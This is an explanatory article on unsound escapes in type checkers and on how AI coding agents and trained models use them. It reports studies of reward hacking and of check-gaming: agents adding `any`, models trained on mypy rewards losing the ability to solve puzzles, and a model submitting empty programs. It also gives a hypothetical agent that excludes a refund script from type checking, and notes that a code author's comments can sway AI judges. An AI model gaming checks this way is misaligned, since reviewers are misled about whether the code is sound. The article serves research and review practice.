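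An `Any` doesn't necessarily mean the code has a fault, either. In a study of TypeScript projects cited by Nsofor and Greenman, Bogner and Merkel found that projects with more `any` tended to have more "code smells", or signs of poor design. They found no link between the use of `any` and the share of changes that fixed bugs.

A reviewer who rejected every `Any` would therefore reject a lot of ordinary code, including thousands of dictionaries in these 221 projects alone. Some authors would respond with better types, but others would write a `cast` or an ignore comment, which would remove the `Any` and leave the value unchecked.

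## How AI coding agents use the gaps

AI coding agents can bypass the type checker in the same ways as human programmers, and in 2025 they seem to have done so more often. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared TypeScript pull requests from five agents with pull requests from people. The agents' requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for people's. Agents also used more type assertions and non-null assertions, which the checker accepts without evidence. Even so, projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and 25.3% of the people's.

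### The pull-request study

The requests come from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests by agents and people. Lee and colleagues filtered the collection in two stages to keep only requests that changed types. They first used regular expressions (text patterns) to search the code for type syntax and the descriptions for words such as "nullable". They then used an AI model, GPT-4o, to classify whether each remaining request concerned types, and a second GPT-4o agent to review that classification. This left 545 requests from agents and 269 from people.

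| Author | Different type features per request | `any` added for each one removed | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.50 | 2.34 | 60.3% |
| Cursor | 5.96 | 2.46 | 50.6% |
| Claude Code | 6.74 | More than 1 | 50.0% |
| Devin | 5.79 | More than 1 | 42.4% |
| Copilot | 5.57 | Less than 1 | 33.0% |
| People | 2.66 | – | 25.3% |

Lee and colleagues describe agents as nine times more likely to introduce `any`. That figure is the ratio of the average counts, so it doesn't measure how much more likely an agent is to add one. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, is only 0.32. That implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Counts can't be negative, so a few requests probably added many `any`s while most added few or none.

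The gap in type features is much larger relative to its spread (d = 1.45). Agents used more of every construct in the comparison, including those that make types more precise, so some of the extra `any`s may come from agents writing more type code.

The counts are per request, with no reported adjustment for size. Size alone probably doesn't explain a ninefold gap, since *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' and people's requests in AIDev differ little in lines added or changed. They differ more in how many files they touch. But that comparison included requests that weren't about types, and the sizes could be different for those that were.

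The agents' tasks may differ too. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorted the agents' pull requests in AIDev by purpose. Codex had 10,019 that added features and 4,338 that fixed bugs, while Copilot had 1,661 and 1,993. A new feature needs new types, while a fix is more likely to change existing ones. This might partly explain why Copilot removed more `any`s than it added.

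The filter is a smaller concern. The researchers checked it against 50 requests they had labelled by hand. Its text patterns found 85% of those about types, and its AI stage made no mistakes. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out errors, though, and the patterns may miss unusual syntax.

The acceptance figures are the weakest part of the study. Lee and colleagues also report that projects rejected 42.6% of agents' requests but 2.6% of people's. Another 72% of people's requests were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. Among requests that did get a decision, projects accepted about 52% of agents' and 91% of people's, which reverses the headline result. Agents may also get easier work, since *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that developers prefer to give them simple tasks such as documentation. The figures therefore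 don't show that reviewers overlook escapes, and Lee and colleagues advise caution about the gap in acceptance rates.

They expected agents to exploit the type system to get past checks, and they conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of type soundness. A finished pull request can't show that motive. An agent might write `any` because the checker rejected a more precise type, or it might write `any` in its first draft because `any` is common in its training data. Distinguishing the two would require a record of the agent's edits that shows whether the checker rejected a precise type before the agent replaced it with `any`.

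The AIDev requests end on August 1, 2025, so the agents are also well over a year old. Comparable counts for 2026 models are hard to find. Oh and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5 on adding types to Python, but they mainly reported its accuracy and cost.

### Why retrying favours escapes

There is a more general reason to expect escapes in code from an agent that works until the checker accepts it:

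1. After a rejection, the agent can try to repair the fault or use an escape.
2. A repair may fail, while an escape nearly always works.
3. The checker accepts the code in either case.
4. The agent stops at the first version that passes, so the method that succeeds more often produces more of the final code.

Suppose the agent tries an escape on a fraction e of its attempts and a repair on the rest. Repairs succeed with probability r, escapes always succeed, and each attempt is independent. The share of errors that end in an escape is then:

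```
e / (e + (1 − e) × r)
```

If the agent tries an escape on one attempt in five and half its repairs succeed, a third of the errors end in an escape. If only one repair in ten succeeds, 71% do. The agent tries escapes at the same rate in both cases, and it doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. Escapes are therefore most common among the errors that were hardest to fix, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs to see.

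Training can make this worse by also raising e. If a model is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its code, an escape always earns the reward but a repair only sometimes does, so training favors escapes.

Adding tests to the reward only partly solves the problem. TypeScript erases types before the code runs, so a function passes or fails the same tests whether its types are precise or `any`. Tests penalise an escape such as `any` only when it hides a bug that they trigger.

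The argument is weaker if repairs are easy, because when r is close to 1, escapes are hardly more common in the final code than in the agent's attempts. Models are getting better at finding the right type. Oh and colleagues report that Aider matched the correct type up to 84.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best specialised tool before theirs. Selection also cannot add escapes if the agent never tries them.

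### Rewards from type checkers

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a reward that depends partly on the number of errors a checker reports. In one example, an agent renames a function, and the number of errors from Pyright, a Python type checker, falls from 5 to 2. The agent earns half a point for each error removed, for a total of 1.5 points. It would earn the same 1.5 points by suppressing three errors with ignore comments, because this part of the reward depends only on the error count.

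The design does block one trick by giving an agent no credit for a drop in errors if the checker examined different parts of the program before and after the agent's changes. Zhang intends the reward to supplement one for completing the task, and reports no training results, so the weakness is theoretical so far.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on Python programming puzzles. They gave one reward for code in which mypy found no problems, including missing annotations, and another for code that passed tests. The table gives the results on 519 new puzzles, where "solved" means that the code passed every test.

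| Model size (parameters) | Reward | Solved | Passed mypy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| | mypy only | 4.4% | 99.8% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% |
| 3 billion | None | 49.9% | 14.1% |
| | mypy only | 46.6% | 93.8% |
| | Both | 55.5% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | None | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| | mypy only | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The smallest model learned to satisfy mypy almost perfectly while losing most of its ability to solve the puzzles. Yao and colleagues don't describe what it wrote. In an earlier experiment, they rewarded a model only for code without security flaws, and it learned to submit programs that were empty or contained only comments, which would also pass a type checker.

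The two larger models are evidence against a simple version of the selection argument. When mypy was the only reward, their puzzle solve rate fell by about three percentage points. But the researchers don't report how many annotations were `Any`, so it isn't clear how much of the rise in mypy passes came from useful types. Puzzles also mostly involve numbers, text and lists, whose types are easy to write. A fairer test would use a large program with types that are hard to write, where bypassing the type checker saves more work.

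When the researchers rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model only for passing tests, it solved more puzzles, but its mypy pass rate stayed at about 15%. This is what we would expect from the argument, since writing better types did little to increase the reward.

Few models are likely to have been trained with a type checker's result as the only reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for code generation on running the code whenever possible, and describes methods that add other signals but keep the final tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) also calls execution the dominant reward. It cites evidence that combining signals can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

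The designer of a training reward could subtract points for escapes, as researchers already do when they grade type-prediction tools. The score from Cassano and colleagues penalises `unknown` twice as heavily as `any`. This makes some sense as a measure of information, since a reader learns very little about a value from `unknown`. But a model trained with this score as its reward would learn to replace `unknown` with `any`, which is less safe.

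Dong and colleagues instead compare each predicted type with the one a person wrote. On their scale from 0 to 1, `Any` in place of `str` scores 0, and `list[Any]` in place of `list[str]` scores 0.5. This penalises `Any` only where the person wrote a more specific type. But the method needs human-written types for comparison, and code that an agent has just written doesn't have them.

### Agents that work until the errors stop

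*Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop like the one in the selection argument. A model adds types to Python code, mypy checks the result, and the model gets any errors back and tries again. The loop ends when mypy reports no errors or after ten rounds.

On 6,000 pieces of code, GPT-4.1-mini's output passed mypy 88.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 65.9%. Their types exactly matched the human-written ones 70.5% and 65.0% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate was therefore about 23 points higher, but its exact-match rate was less than 6 points higher. Many of the mypy failures had causes unrelated to the annotations, such as undefined names, so the pass rate doesn't measure only the quality of the annotations.

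Some of the accepted types were nearly empty:

```python
def _extract_policy_properties(value: Any) -> Dict[Any, Any]:
```

This declares that the function takes anything and returns a dictionary of anything. Bharti and colleagues say models sometimes did this with unfamiliar code, and propose a second pass that flags each `Any` for repair. They don't say whether the example followed an error, so it isn't evidence of selection. The loop also had little to select from, since with GPT-4.1-mini more than 91% of the programs that passed did so on the first attempt.

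An agent can also clear type errors mostly by suppressing them with visible comments in the code. Pohle (2026), in *AgenticTyper*, ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two old JavaScript systems with 81,000 lines of code and 633 type errors. The agents cleared every error in 20 minutes for $25, but they inserted 409 suppression comments to do it. The same job had taken an experienced developer a full working day.

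Pohle judged 383 of these comments necessary and 26 avoidable. The agents had been told to add types without changing what the program did, and to suppress an error with a comment where that was impossible. The comment either marked a real bug for a person to review or explained why the code was valid. After each edit, a script compiled the code, compared the result with the original JavaScript, and alerted the agents if they had changed the program's behaviour. Some of the avoidable comments hid the same bug at several places that used a value, rather than once at its source.

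These agents followed a reasonable policy, and a reviewer would learn a lot from their comments. The type checker's output alone would be of little use, because the bugs were still in the program when the error count reached zero.

Armin Ronacher, a programmer who likes strong type systems, reports in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) that his coding agents did worse with a type checker in the loop than without one. Without one, they wrote types and then largely ignored them. When they had a checker, they would get the program running, check the types only at the end, and then use up much of their context (the text a model can consider at once) fixing errors. Checking after every edit used even more context.

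Complicated types caused the most trouble. The agents guessed how to use the declarations of one TypeScript library, and when errors followed, they made all kinds of changes that didn't help. Go, which has simpler and strictly enforced types, worked much better. Ronacher doesn't say that the agents used escapes, and one person's experience from August 2025 may not hold for current models. Still, this experience suggests that r depends on the language and its libraries as well as the model. If so, an agent that has to satisfy a checker is most likely to use escapes where the types are most complicated.

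### Precise fixes and necessary escapes

Agents sometimes find precise types for errors that would be easy to silence. *Opera* (2026), a system in which a second AI model criticises a coding agent's work, includes an example from the code of Proton's webmail. The agent had to test whether a piece of text was one of a fixed set of mailbox labels:

```ts
Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS).includes(labelID)
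```

TypeScript rejected this harmless line because the array's type allows only those labels, so its `includes` method doesn't accept arbitrary text. Writing `labelID as any` would have removed the error, but the agent neither did that nor properly fixed the error. It fixed a different error and then got sidetracked searching files. The critic then suggested typing the array as `readonly string[]`, which solved the problem.

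This is a proper fix. Every label is a string, so the looser type is accurate, and `readonly` stops later code from adding other strings to the array through that type. But it is a single success selected for the paper, and the idea came from the critic.

Broader evidence comes from *Generative Compilation* (2026), which gives a model feedback from the Rust compiler while the model is still writing a program. Fewer programs failed to compile and more worked correctly than with the usual feedback after the program is finished. Correctness would probably not have improved if the model had only been finding ways to silence the compiler.

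Escapes may also make an agent's later work harder. *MultiPL-E* (2022) replaced the types in TypeScript function signatures with `any` and had Codex, an early OpenAI model, write the functions. Codex's score fell by 2.5%. Removing type annotations in Python had no significant effect, and a 2022 result is weak evidence about current agents. Still, an agent that will work on the same code again has some reason to write good types.

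In other cases no precise type is available. Yee and Guha give this JavaScript function:

```js
function f(x) { return x + x; }
f(1);     // 2
f("a");   // "aa"
```

Declaring `x` as a number makes the second call an error, and declaring it as a string makes the first call an error. Declaring it as `number | string` causes an error inside the function, because TypeScript doesn't allow `+` between two values that could each be a number or a string. TypeScript accepts only `any` as the annotation for `x` here. A programmer could restructure the code, but agents told not to change the program's behaviour, like Pohle's, often can't. Many of the 383 suppressions may therefore be due more to the limits of the task than to agents taking shortcuts.

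How much agents rely on escapes probably also depends on their instructions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that much of the revision of agents' pull requests concerned project conventions that developers could have stated at the start. A rule about `any` is that kind of convention. Lee and colleagues didn't examine what users asked for, so some of the `any`s they counted may come from projects that gave the agent no such rule.

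General instructions may not be enough. When Yao and colleagues told their untrained models to write maintainable code, the 7-billion-parameter model's mypy pass rate rose from 15.8% to 23.1%, and the smallest model's fell slightly. Specific instructions can at least control how an agent uses an escape. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which handles warnings in Java code, decides whether each warning is genuine, then fixes or suppresses it. Its prompt includes an instruction to prefer a single-line comment over an annotation on a whole class, which could also hide warnings about code added later.

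Researchers could measure the effect of a rule against `any` by giving one agent the same tasks with and without the rule. They would need to count type assertions and `@ts-ignore` comments as well as uses of `any`.

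## Closing or recording the gaps

Banning `any` is the easiest way to close gaps in type checking, but it closes the fewest. Stronger remedies test values while the program runs or confine unchecked code to marked places that a tool can list. A complete list of these exceptions can be more useful to a reviewer than a ban.

### Strict settings and lint rules

A linter reports code patterns a project doesn't want, including ones the type checker accepts. TypeScript projects often use ESLint with the typescript-eslint rules. One of these, `no-explicit-any`, reports every `any` written in the project's source. Others report non-null assertions and comments that suppress type errors.

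None of those rules would report the other company's order, because its `any` comes from TypeScript's declaration of `JSON.parse`. A second group of rules examines the type of each expression instead of the text. `no-unsafe-assignment` reports the line that stores the parsed order, and `no-unsafe-argument` reports the call that passes `order.total` to `addFee`. These rules make the linter slower, since it also has to work out the types, and they can produce many reports in an old project. An author can also use a comment to switch off a lint rule for one line, unless the reviewer runs ESLint with the option that ignores such comments.

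Some checkers have built-in strictness levels. The documentation for Sorbet, a gradual type checker for Ruby, describes levels that control where a file may use `T.untyped`, Sorbet's dynamic type. At the payments company Stripe, the vast majority of files in the main codebase had reached the level `typed: true`, but most methods still had no declared types. Counting files by level can therefore make a program look better checked than it is.

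A team with thousands of existing `any`s can set a limit at the current number and only lower it. That stops the total from growing, but an agent could remove an `any` from a log message, add one to the refund routine, and stay within the limit. Reporting the location of each new `any` avoids this problem.

These rules do not catch the unmarked gaps. The program that added a string to an array of numbers passes them all because it contains no `any`, assertion or comment. One lint rule makes programmers declare methods in the style that TypeScript checks strictly, which closes the method gap in the project's own interfaces. It has no effect on `push`, because TypeScript's library declares that method. A false declaration for a JavaScript function also passes all these rules.

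### Checking data at the edge

A program can test outside data when it arrives, before any typed code uses it. This function repairs the order program:

```ts
function parseOrder(text: string): { total: number } {
  const data: unknown = JSON.parse(text);
  if (typeof data === "object" && data !== null &&
      "total" in data && typeof data.total === "number") {
    return { total: data.total };
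  }
  throw new Error("total must be a number");
}

const order = parseOrder('{"total": "100"}');   // stops here
const due: number = addFee(order.total);
```

Because `data` has type `unknown`, the checker would reject the `return` line if the programmer left out the last test. With the test, the program stops with an error message instead of producing a bill for 1005.

If the other company always sends totals as text, the shop should convert them to numbers. `Number("100")` gives 100, but `Number("")` gives 0, so the function would also have to reject empty text. Otherwise, an order with no amount would produce a bill for 5.

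Each source of outside data, such as a web form, file or database, needs its own validator. Schema libraries such as Zod reduce the work by deriving both the static type and the run-time check from one description, so the two stay consistent. The check runs once each time data arrives, which usually takes little time compared with checking at every boundary between typed and untyped code.

Validation doesn't help with values that go wrong later, as in the array program. It also adds the validators to the trusted base, and TypeScript accepts false ones:

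```ts
function isNumber(x: unknown): x is number {
  return true;
}
```

Because the result type is `x is number`, the checker treats `x` as a number whenever the function returns true. TypeScript never checks that the function body justifies this. A reviewer can catch the mistake fairly easily, since validators are short and are in known places, and passing `"100"` to this one reveals it immediately.

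Sorbet can add a similar run-time check to the arguments and result of every method with a declared type. In an example from its documentation, a method returns the length of a name but is wrongly declared to return text. The static checker can't detect the mistake because the name is untyped, but the run-time check fails when the method returns.

### Sound gradual typing in industrial languages

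Safe TypeScript, a 2015 compiler from Microsoft Research, combines stricter static rules with run-time checks for what it can't verify statically. It rejects the array program because it allows a looser element type only when code can't modify the array through that type. When typed code passes an object to code that uses `any`, the compiler attaches a record of the types the object's fields must keep. In one example, untyped code receives a circle and tries to replace its centre with an object whose `x` is a string. The run-time check stops the program at the assignment, before typed code reads the centre.

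The main theorem is that a compiled program takes the same steps as the original, except that a failed check may stop it early. The shop's first version would stop when `order.total` was passed to `addFee`.

Safe TypeScript's run-time checks slowed six benchmark programs without type annotations by a factor of 22 on average and 72 at most. After the researchers added types, the average slowdown was 6.5%. They also compiled Safe TypeScript with itself. About 80,000 of its 90,000 lines came from Microsoft's own TypeScript compiler, whose developers had required explicit types wherever the checker would otherwise infer `any`. The stricter rules still produced 478 errors, three of which were almost certainly bugs, and one researcher fixed them all in about eight hours. Running the compiler's tests then caused 26 run-time checks to fail. The checks slowed the compiler by 15%.

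This is rare evidence of how much TypeScript's gaps matter in carefully typed code. The gaps hid real faults, but not many. The reported overhead may be optimistic. It was much higher when the researchers tried the next version of Microsoft's compiler, because that version described objects by their fields instead of by named classes, and such types take longer to check.

Safe TypeScript was a branch of TypeScript 0.9.5, so its compiler can't process most code written for the language as it stood in October 2026, described in *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 Beta* (Rosenwasser, 2026).

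Meta has put sound gradual types into production, mainly to make its software faster. *Gradual Soundness* (Lu, Greenman and colleagues, 2022) describes Static Python, which engineers at Instagram built for the company's web server. A typed function checks its arguments on entry, so calling `add_fee("100")` from untyped code fails before the body runs. If the caller is typed too, the compiler can skip the check. For dictionaries, programmers choose between `Dict[str, int]`, which guarantees only that the value is a dictionary, and `CheckedDict[str, int]`, which also guarantees the types of its keys and values but requires changing the code wherever the program creates such a dictionary.

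Static Python doesn't have the gradual guarantee. If a typed class has a method that returns an `int`, a typed subclass can't leave out the return type. This prevents an author from silencing an error by loosening that type, although moving the subclass to an untyped module still avoids the error. However, Static Python also replaces any annotation it doesn't support with the dynamic type. In 2022 that included sets, so a reviewer could read `Set[int]` in the source even though nothing enforced it.

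By December 2021 the team had converted 541 of the Instagram server's thousands of modules to Static Python, 417 of them by changing one code generator. The conversion let servers at full load handle 3.7% more requests per second. Only nine modules used the fully checked collections. Lu and colleagues found 21 significant issues in Static Python, including five soundness bugs, while building a formal model of the language. Instagram was running the language in production at the time.

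Static Python is now part of *CinderX*, a Meta extension that works with standard Python 3.14. The extension's June 2026 release page lists it as in production at Instagram and experimental for everyone else.

Elixir, which runs on the Erlang virtual machine, needs no added checks. Castagna and Duboc (2024), in *Guard Analysis and Safe Erasure Gradual Typing*, prove soundness for a type system that erases types but takes account of the tests that the virtual machine makes anyway. Here is the shop's function in Elixir:

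```elixir
def add_fee(total), do: total + 5
```

Erlang's `+` raises an error unless both sides are numbers, so `add_fee` returns a number or fails no matter what untyped code passes in, and the checker can rely on that. Castagna and Duboc call such a function strong. A function that only returns the second item of a pair isn't strong, because nothing tests the item, but a programmer can make it strong by adding a condition that Elixir tests on every call. The method wouldn't work for TypeScript's `addFee`, because JavaScript's `+` also accepts text.

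The released checker is more lenient than the theory allows. Valim (2026) explains in *Elixir v1.20 released* that since June 2026 Elixir has checked every program without requiring type annotations, and reports only code that is certain to fail if it runs. For example, if a value is either an integer or text and the program divides it by 100, the checker reports nothing, because the value might be an integer. If the program looks up a key in that value, the checker reports an error, because neither an integer nor text has keys.

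A rejection from Elixir's type checker is therefore close to proof of a fault, while an acceptance means only that the checker found no certain failure. Valim says Elixir will add type signatures only if the team can make several features fast enough, and the team was still researching one of them in June. Version 1.20 was still the newest line receiving security fixes on October 29, according to *Paraxial.io 2.13.0 Scans Elixir for Known Vulnerabilities* (2026). The checker's implementation has also had soundness bugs, and Elixir's changelog includes a fix for an unsound rule about the functions `min` and `max`.

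### Rust and its unsafe code

Rust has no dynamic type of the kind gradual typing uses. Its checker tracks which part of a program owns each value, and rejects code that might use memory after freeing it. Code that needs more freedom must be marked `unsafe`. According to *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026), this lets a program follow raw pointers, which are memory addresses that the checker doesn't track, and call functions marked unsafe, including functions written in C. It also lets a programmer declare that threads can safely share values of a type, which the compiler doesn't check. The ordinary rules still apply to everything else in the marked code.

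RustBelt, a machine-checked proof from 2018, establishes semantic soundness for a core version of Rust. A library with unsafe code must behave as its types specify, however a safe program calls it. If someone proves this for every library a program uses, and the rest is safe Rust, the whole program is free of undefined behaviour, including memory errors and unsynchronised access by several threads. RustBelt proves it for several standard libraries, but most libraries have no such proof.

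Momeu and Sen used AI agents to search 19 widely used Rust libraries and tools, most of which wrap C or C++ code, and found 213 bugs that allow undefined behaviour. One is in `ssh2`, a library for connecting to remote computers. A function returns text stored in memory that belongs to a C library, and calling the function again frees that memory. Rust's checker still lets an example program print the text from the first call. That program forbids unsafe code with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, but the line doesn't apply to the libraries the program uses.

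These libraries were likely places to find such bugs, so the count isn't representative of Rust code in general. It also includes violations of proposed rules about shared memory that do no damage with current compilers. But nearly all the findings came with a program that reproduces the fault, so maintainers didn't have to rely on an agent's judgement. They had fixed 24 of the 78 findings reported to them. The median audit cost under $50, cheap enough to repeat whenever a wrapper changes.

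Translating C into Rust doesn't automatically remove unsafe code. C2Rust, a rule-based translator, turns every C pointer into a raw pointer, and *ENCRUST* (2026) notes that the result is no more memory-safe than the original. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) compared C2Rust with AI systems on 338 test cases. They ran their own method, ACTOR, with three coding agents. In the rows marked "one query", a model translated the whole project in a single response.

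| System | Cases that passed their tests | Share of unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 325 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex | 244 | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one query | 156 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, one query | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 2% |

The systems with the least unsafe code also failed most often, so a low share of unsafe code can mean that a system failed to translate the hard programs. The benchmark requires some unsafe code, because translated libraries must accept raw pointers from C callers. On a small texture generator, the agents' translations were at most 5% unsafe, compared with 31% for C2Rust.

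A translator can also forbid unsafe code and let the compiler enforce the ban. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* does this in every translated module and tries again after a failed build. The agent can't get a passing build by using unsafe code, the main way around the compiler's checks, but its code can still do the wrong thing. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that newer translators reduced some unsafe patterns but often introduced other problems, such as new ways to crash and slower code.

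### Lean and its axioms

Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof by type checking it, using a small program called the kernel.

```lean
def addFee (total : Nat) : Nat := total + 5

theorem fee_is_added (t : Nat) : addFee t = t + 5 := rfl

theorem no_free_orders (t : Nat) : t > 0 := sorry
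```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up. The first theorem is that `addFee` adds 5, and `rfl` proves it by working out both sides. The second is false, since `t` could be 0, but Lean accepts it because `sorry` stands in for any missing proof. People can use `sorry` while a proof is unfinished, and Lean gives a warning when they do. An author can also declare the false statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without a warning.

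Both escapes appear in the output of one command:

```lean
#print axioms no_free_orders
-- 'no_free_orders' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The command checks every theorem that the proof uses, directly or indirectly, so it also detects a `sorry` hidden in a distant file. For `fee_is_added`, it reports no axioms. Many ordinary proofs depend on up to three standard axioms, and a reviewer can look for any others. The reviewer should run the command separately, because an author could paste in a false result or change how Lean displays the real one.

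Proofs about software in other languages require trust in more components. Valim (2026), in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*, introduces Lynx, which translates Elixir functions into Lean so that people can prove properties of them. A proof is reliable only if the translation, Lynx's model of the Erlang system and Lean's kernel have no relevant bugs, and Valim warns users to expect some. Proofs also take work. It took about 25 lines to prove that a two-line function gives the same total whether it sums two lists separately or joined together. Lynx has already uncovered bugs and gaps in Elixir's own type checker.

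### Escapes that a tool can list

If a program may contain unrecorded escapes from type checking, the checker's acceptance doesn't establish that the program has the guaranteed property, because an unchecked part may violate it. If every escape is listed, acceptance means that the program has the property as long as the listed parts behave as their types specify. The reviewer can then concentrate on those parts.

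Recording escapes also changes what an agent can gain by retrying. If it uses a recorded escape to get its code accepted, the escape will appear in the list. Acceptance with an empty list is therefore evidence about the code, even if the agent is only trying to get it accepted.

Lists differ in what they cover:

| Language | What a tool can list | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript with lint rules | `any`, assertions, non-null marks and ignore comments | Faults allowed by the rules for arrays and methods |
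| Rust | `unsafe` code in the program and its libraries | The conditions that make each block safe |
| Lean | Every axiom behind a theorem | Whether the theorem states what people wanted |

Rust's list is complete only if it includes libraries, which requires a separate tool such as `cargo-geiger`. Entries also vary in how much information they give a reviewer. A Lean axiom states exactly what the proof assumes, while an `any` doesn't indicate what the value should be. Unsafe Rust falls in between, because programmers are supposed to write down the conditions for using an unsafe function safely. Momeu and Sen counted incomplete conditions as defects and found 33.

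In a language with unmarked gaps, banning visible escapes can make faults harder to find. An agent that can't write `any` may repair the fault, or it may try a false validator or an unsafe method type, which are less visible. This follows from the selection argument, but the size of the effect is unknown. Pohle's agents left comments a reviewer could inspect. Under a ban, they would have had to leave those errors in place or find a less visible way to remove them. For TypeScript, it may work better to allow marked escapes, require a reason for each, and show the reviewer every new one.

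### Whether AI makes gradual typing unnecessary

Gradual typing spares programmers the work of writing everything in a strict language, and AI can now do much of that work. *The New Blub Paradox*, an essay by a Haskell programmer, argues that teams should therefore stop choosing TypeScript by default. Programmers could remember where the types were unreliable in code they wrote themselves, but nobody knows this about code a model wrote. Reviewers can't keep up with the volume of generated code, but a sound compiler can. The essay also argues that TypeScript's unsoundness is permanent and will outlast models' greater fluency in the language. Its evidence is a Haskell library for handling web pages, which the author built with heavy help from a model and believes is the fastest of its kind in any language.

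That is one project by an expert in the language, so it shows what is possible rather than what a typical team should expect. The essay's claim that libraries matter less when a model can write replacements is also weaker than it looks. A replacement avoids the risk of a malicious package, but it is new code that someone has to review, and it lacks the years of use that exposed faults in the original. Strict languages also have ways to bypass their checks, as Rust's wrappers show. The essay accepts that TypeScript makes sense for browser code, for teams that already use it, and for projects that need its libraries.

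The main reason to keep gradual typing is existing software. Sorbet's documentation says that rewriting large codebases completely is expensive and dangerous, and recommends adding types file by file or team by team. AI has reduced the expense. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes agents that freely restructure C programs to satisfy Rust's ownership rules. The danger is that the new program behaves differently from the old one, which tests may not reveal. Schesch and Ernst's 338 cases averaged only 132 lines. In a second benchmark, whose tests people had translated from C by hand, they found errors in 13 of 100 test suites.

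Adding types to JavaScript is easier to verify than rewriting the program in Rust or Haskell, because a script like Pohle's can confirm that nothing else in the program has changed. A rewrite has no such simple test, so reviewers who are already short of time have to check the entire program. AI agents can also add types in hours to a program that would once have stayed half-typed for years.

The argument for a strict language is strong for a new service with few ties to existing code. A large working system has more to gain from adding types step by step. The shop would have to check the other company's orders in any language, since they arrive as JSON. In Rust or Haskell, though, its programmers couldn't pass the total to `addFee` in ordinary safe code without first converting it to a number, and that conversion would fail if the total wasn't numeric.

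## Whether the checker's verdict is independent of the code's author

A strict language leaves an agent fewer ways to get faulty code accepted, but the agent may still be able to change what the checker checks. A verdict can be independent of the code's author in three senses:

- Mechanism: the verdict comes from fixed rules, so no explanation from the author can sway it.
- Errors: the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the author's.
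- Inputs: the author doesn't control what the checker examines, or what it checks the code against.

A checker can be independent in mechanism but not in inputs. Suppose the online shop keeps its refund routine in a separate script, `refund.ts`. Someone asks an agent to clear the project's type errors, and the agent adds the last line of these settings:

```json
{
  "compilerOptions": { "strict": true },
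  "include": ["src"],
  "exclude": ["src/refund.ts"]
}
```

No other file imports the script, so TypeScript stops reading it and reports no errors. The checker still applies the same strict rules, as it would for any author. But the bad call is still in the refund routine, and its author chose to leave it out of the check.

An AI judge's mechanism is not even independent of the code's author, because the author's comments become part of the judge's prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) cites research in which leading instructions and prompt framing manipulate a model's behaviour. In a TypeScript file, comments affect the type checker only if they are one of a few fixed commands, such as `@ts-ignore`.

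### Shared mistakes

A second AI model is most useful as a judge if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions and 71 models' answers to another set of about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

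Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It overrated models from its own company the most.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasting errors are weaker evidence of a shared blind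 spot, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

```
both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each judge accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both judges accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written verdicts, both accept 2.1%.

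A common remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, using probes (small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity). With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The judges' accuracy mattered at least as much as their diversity. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

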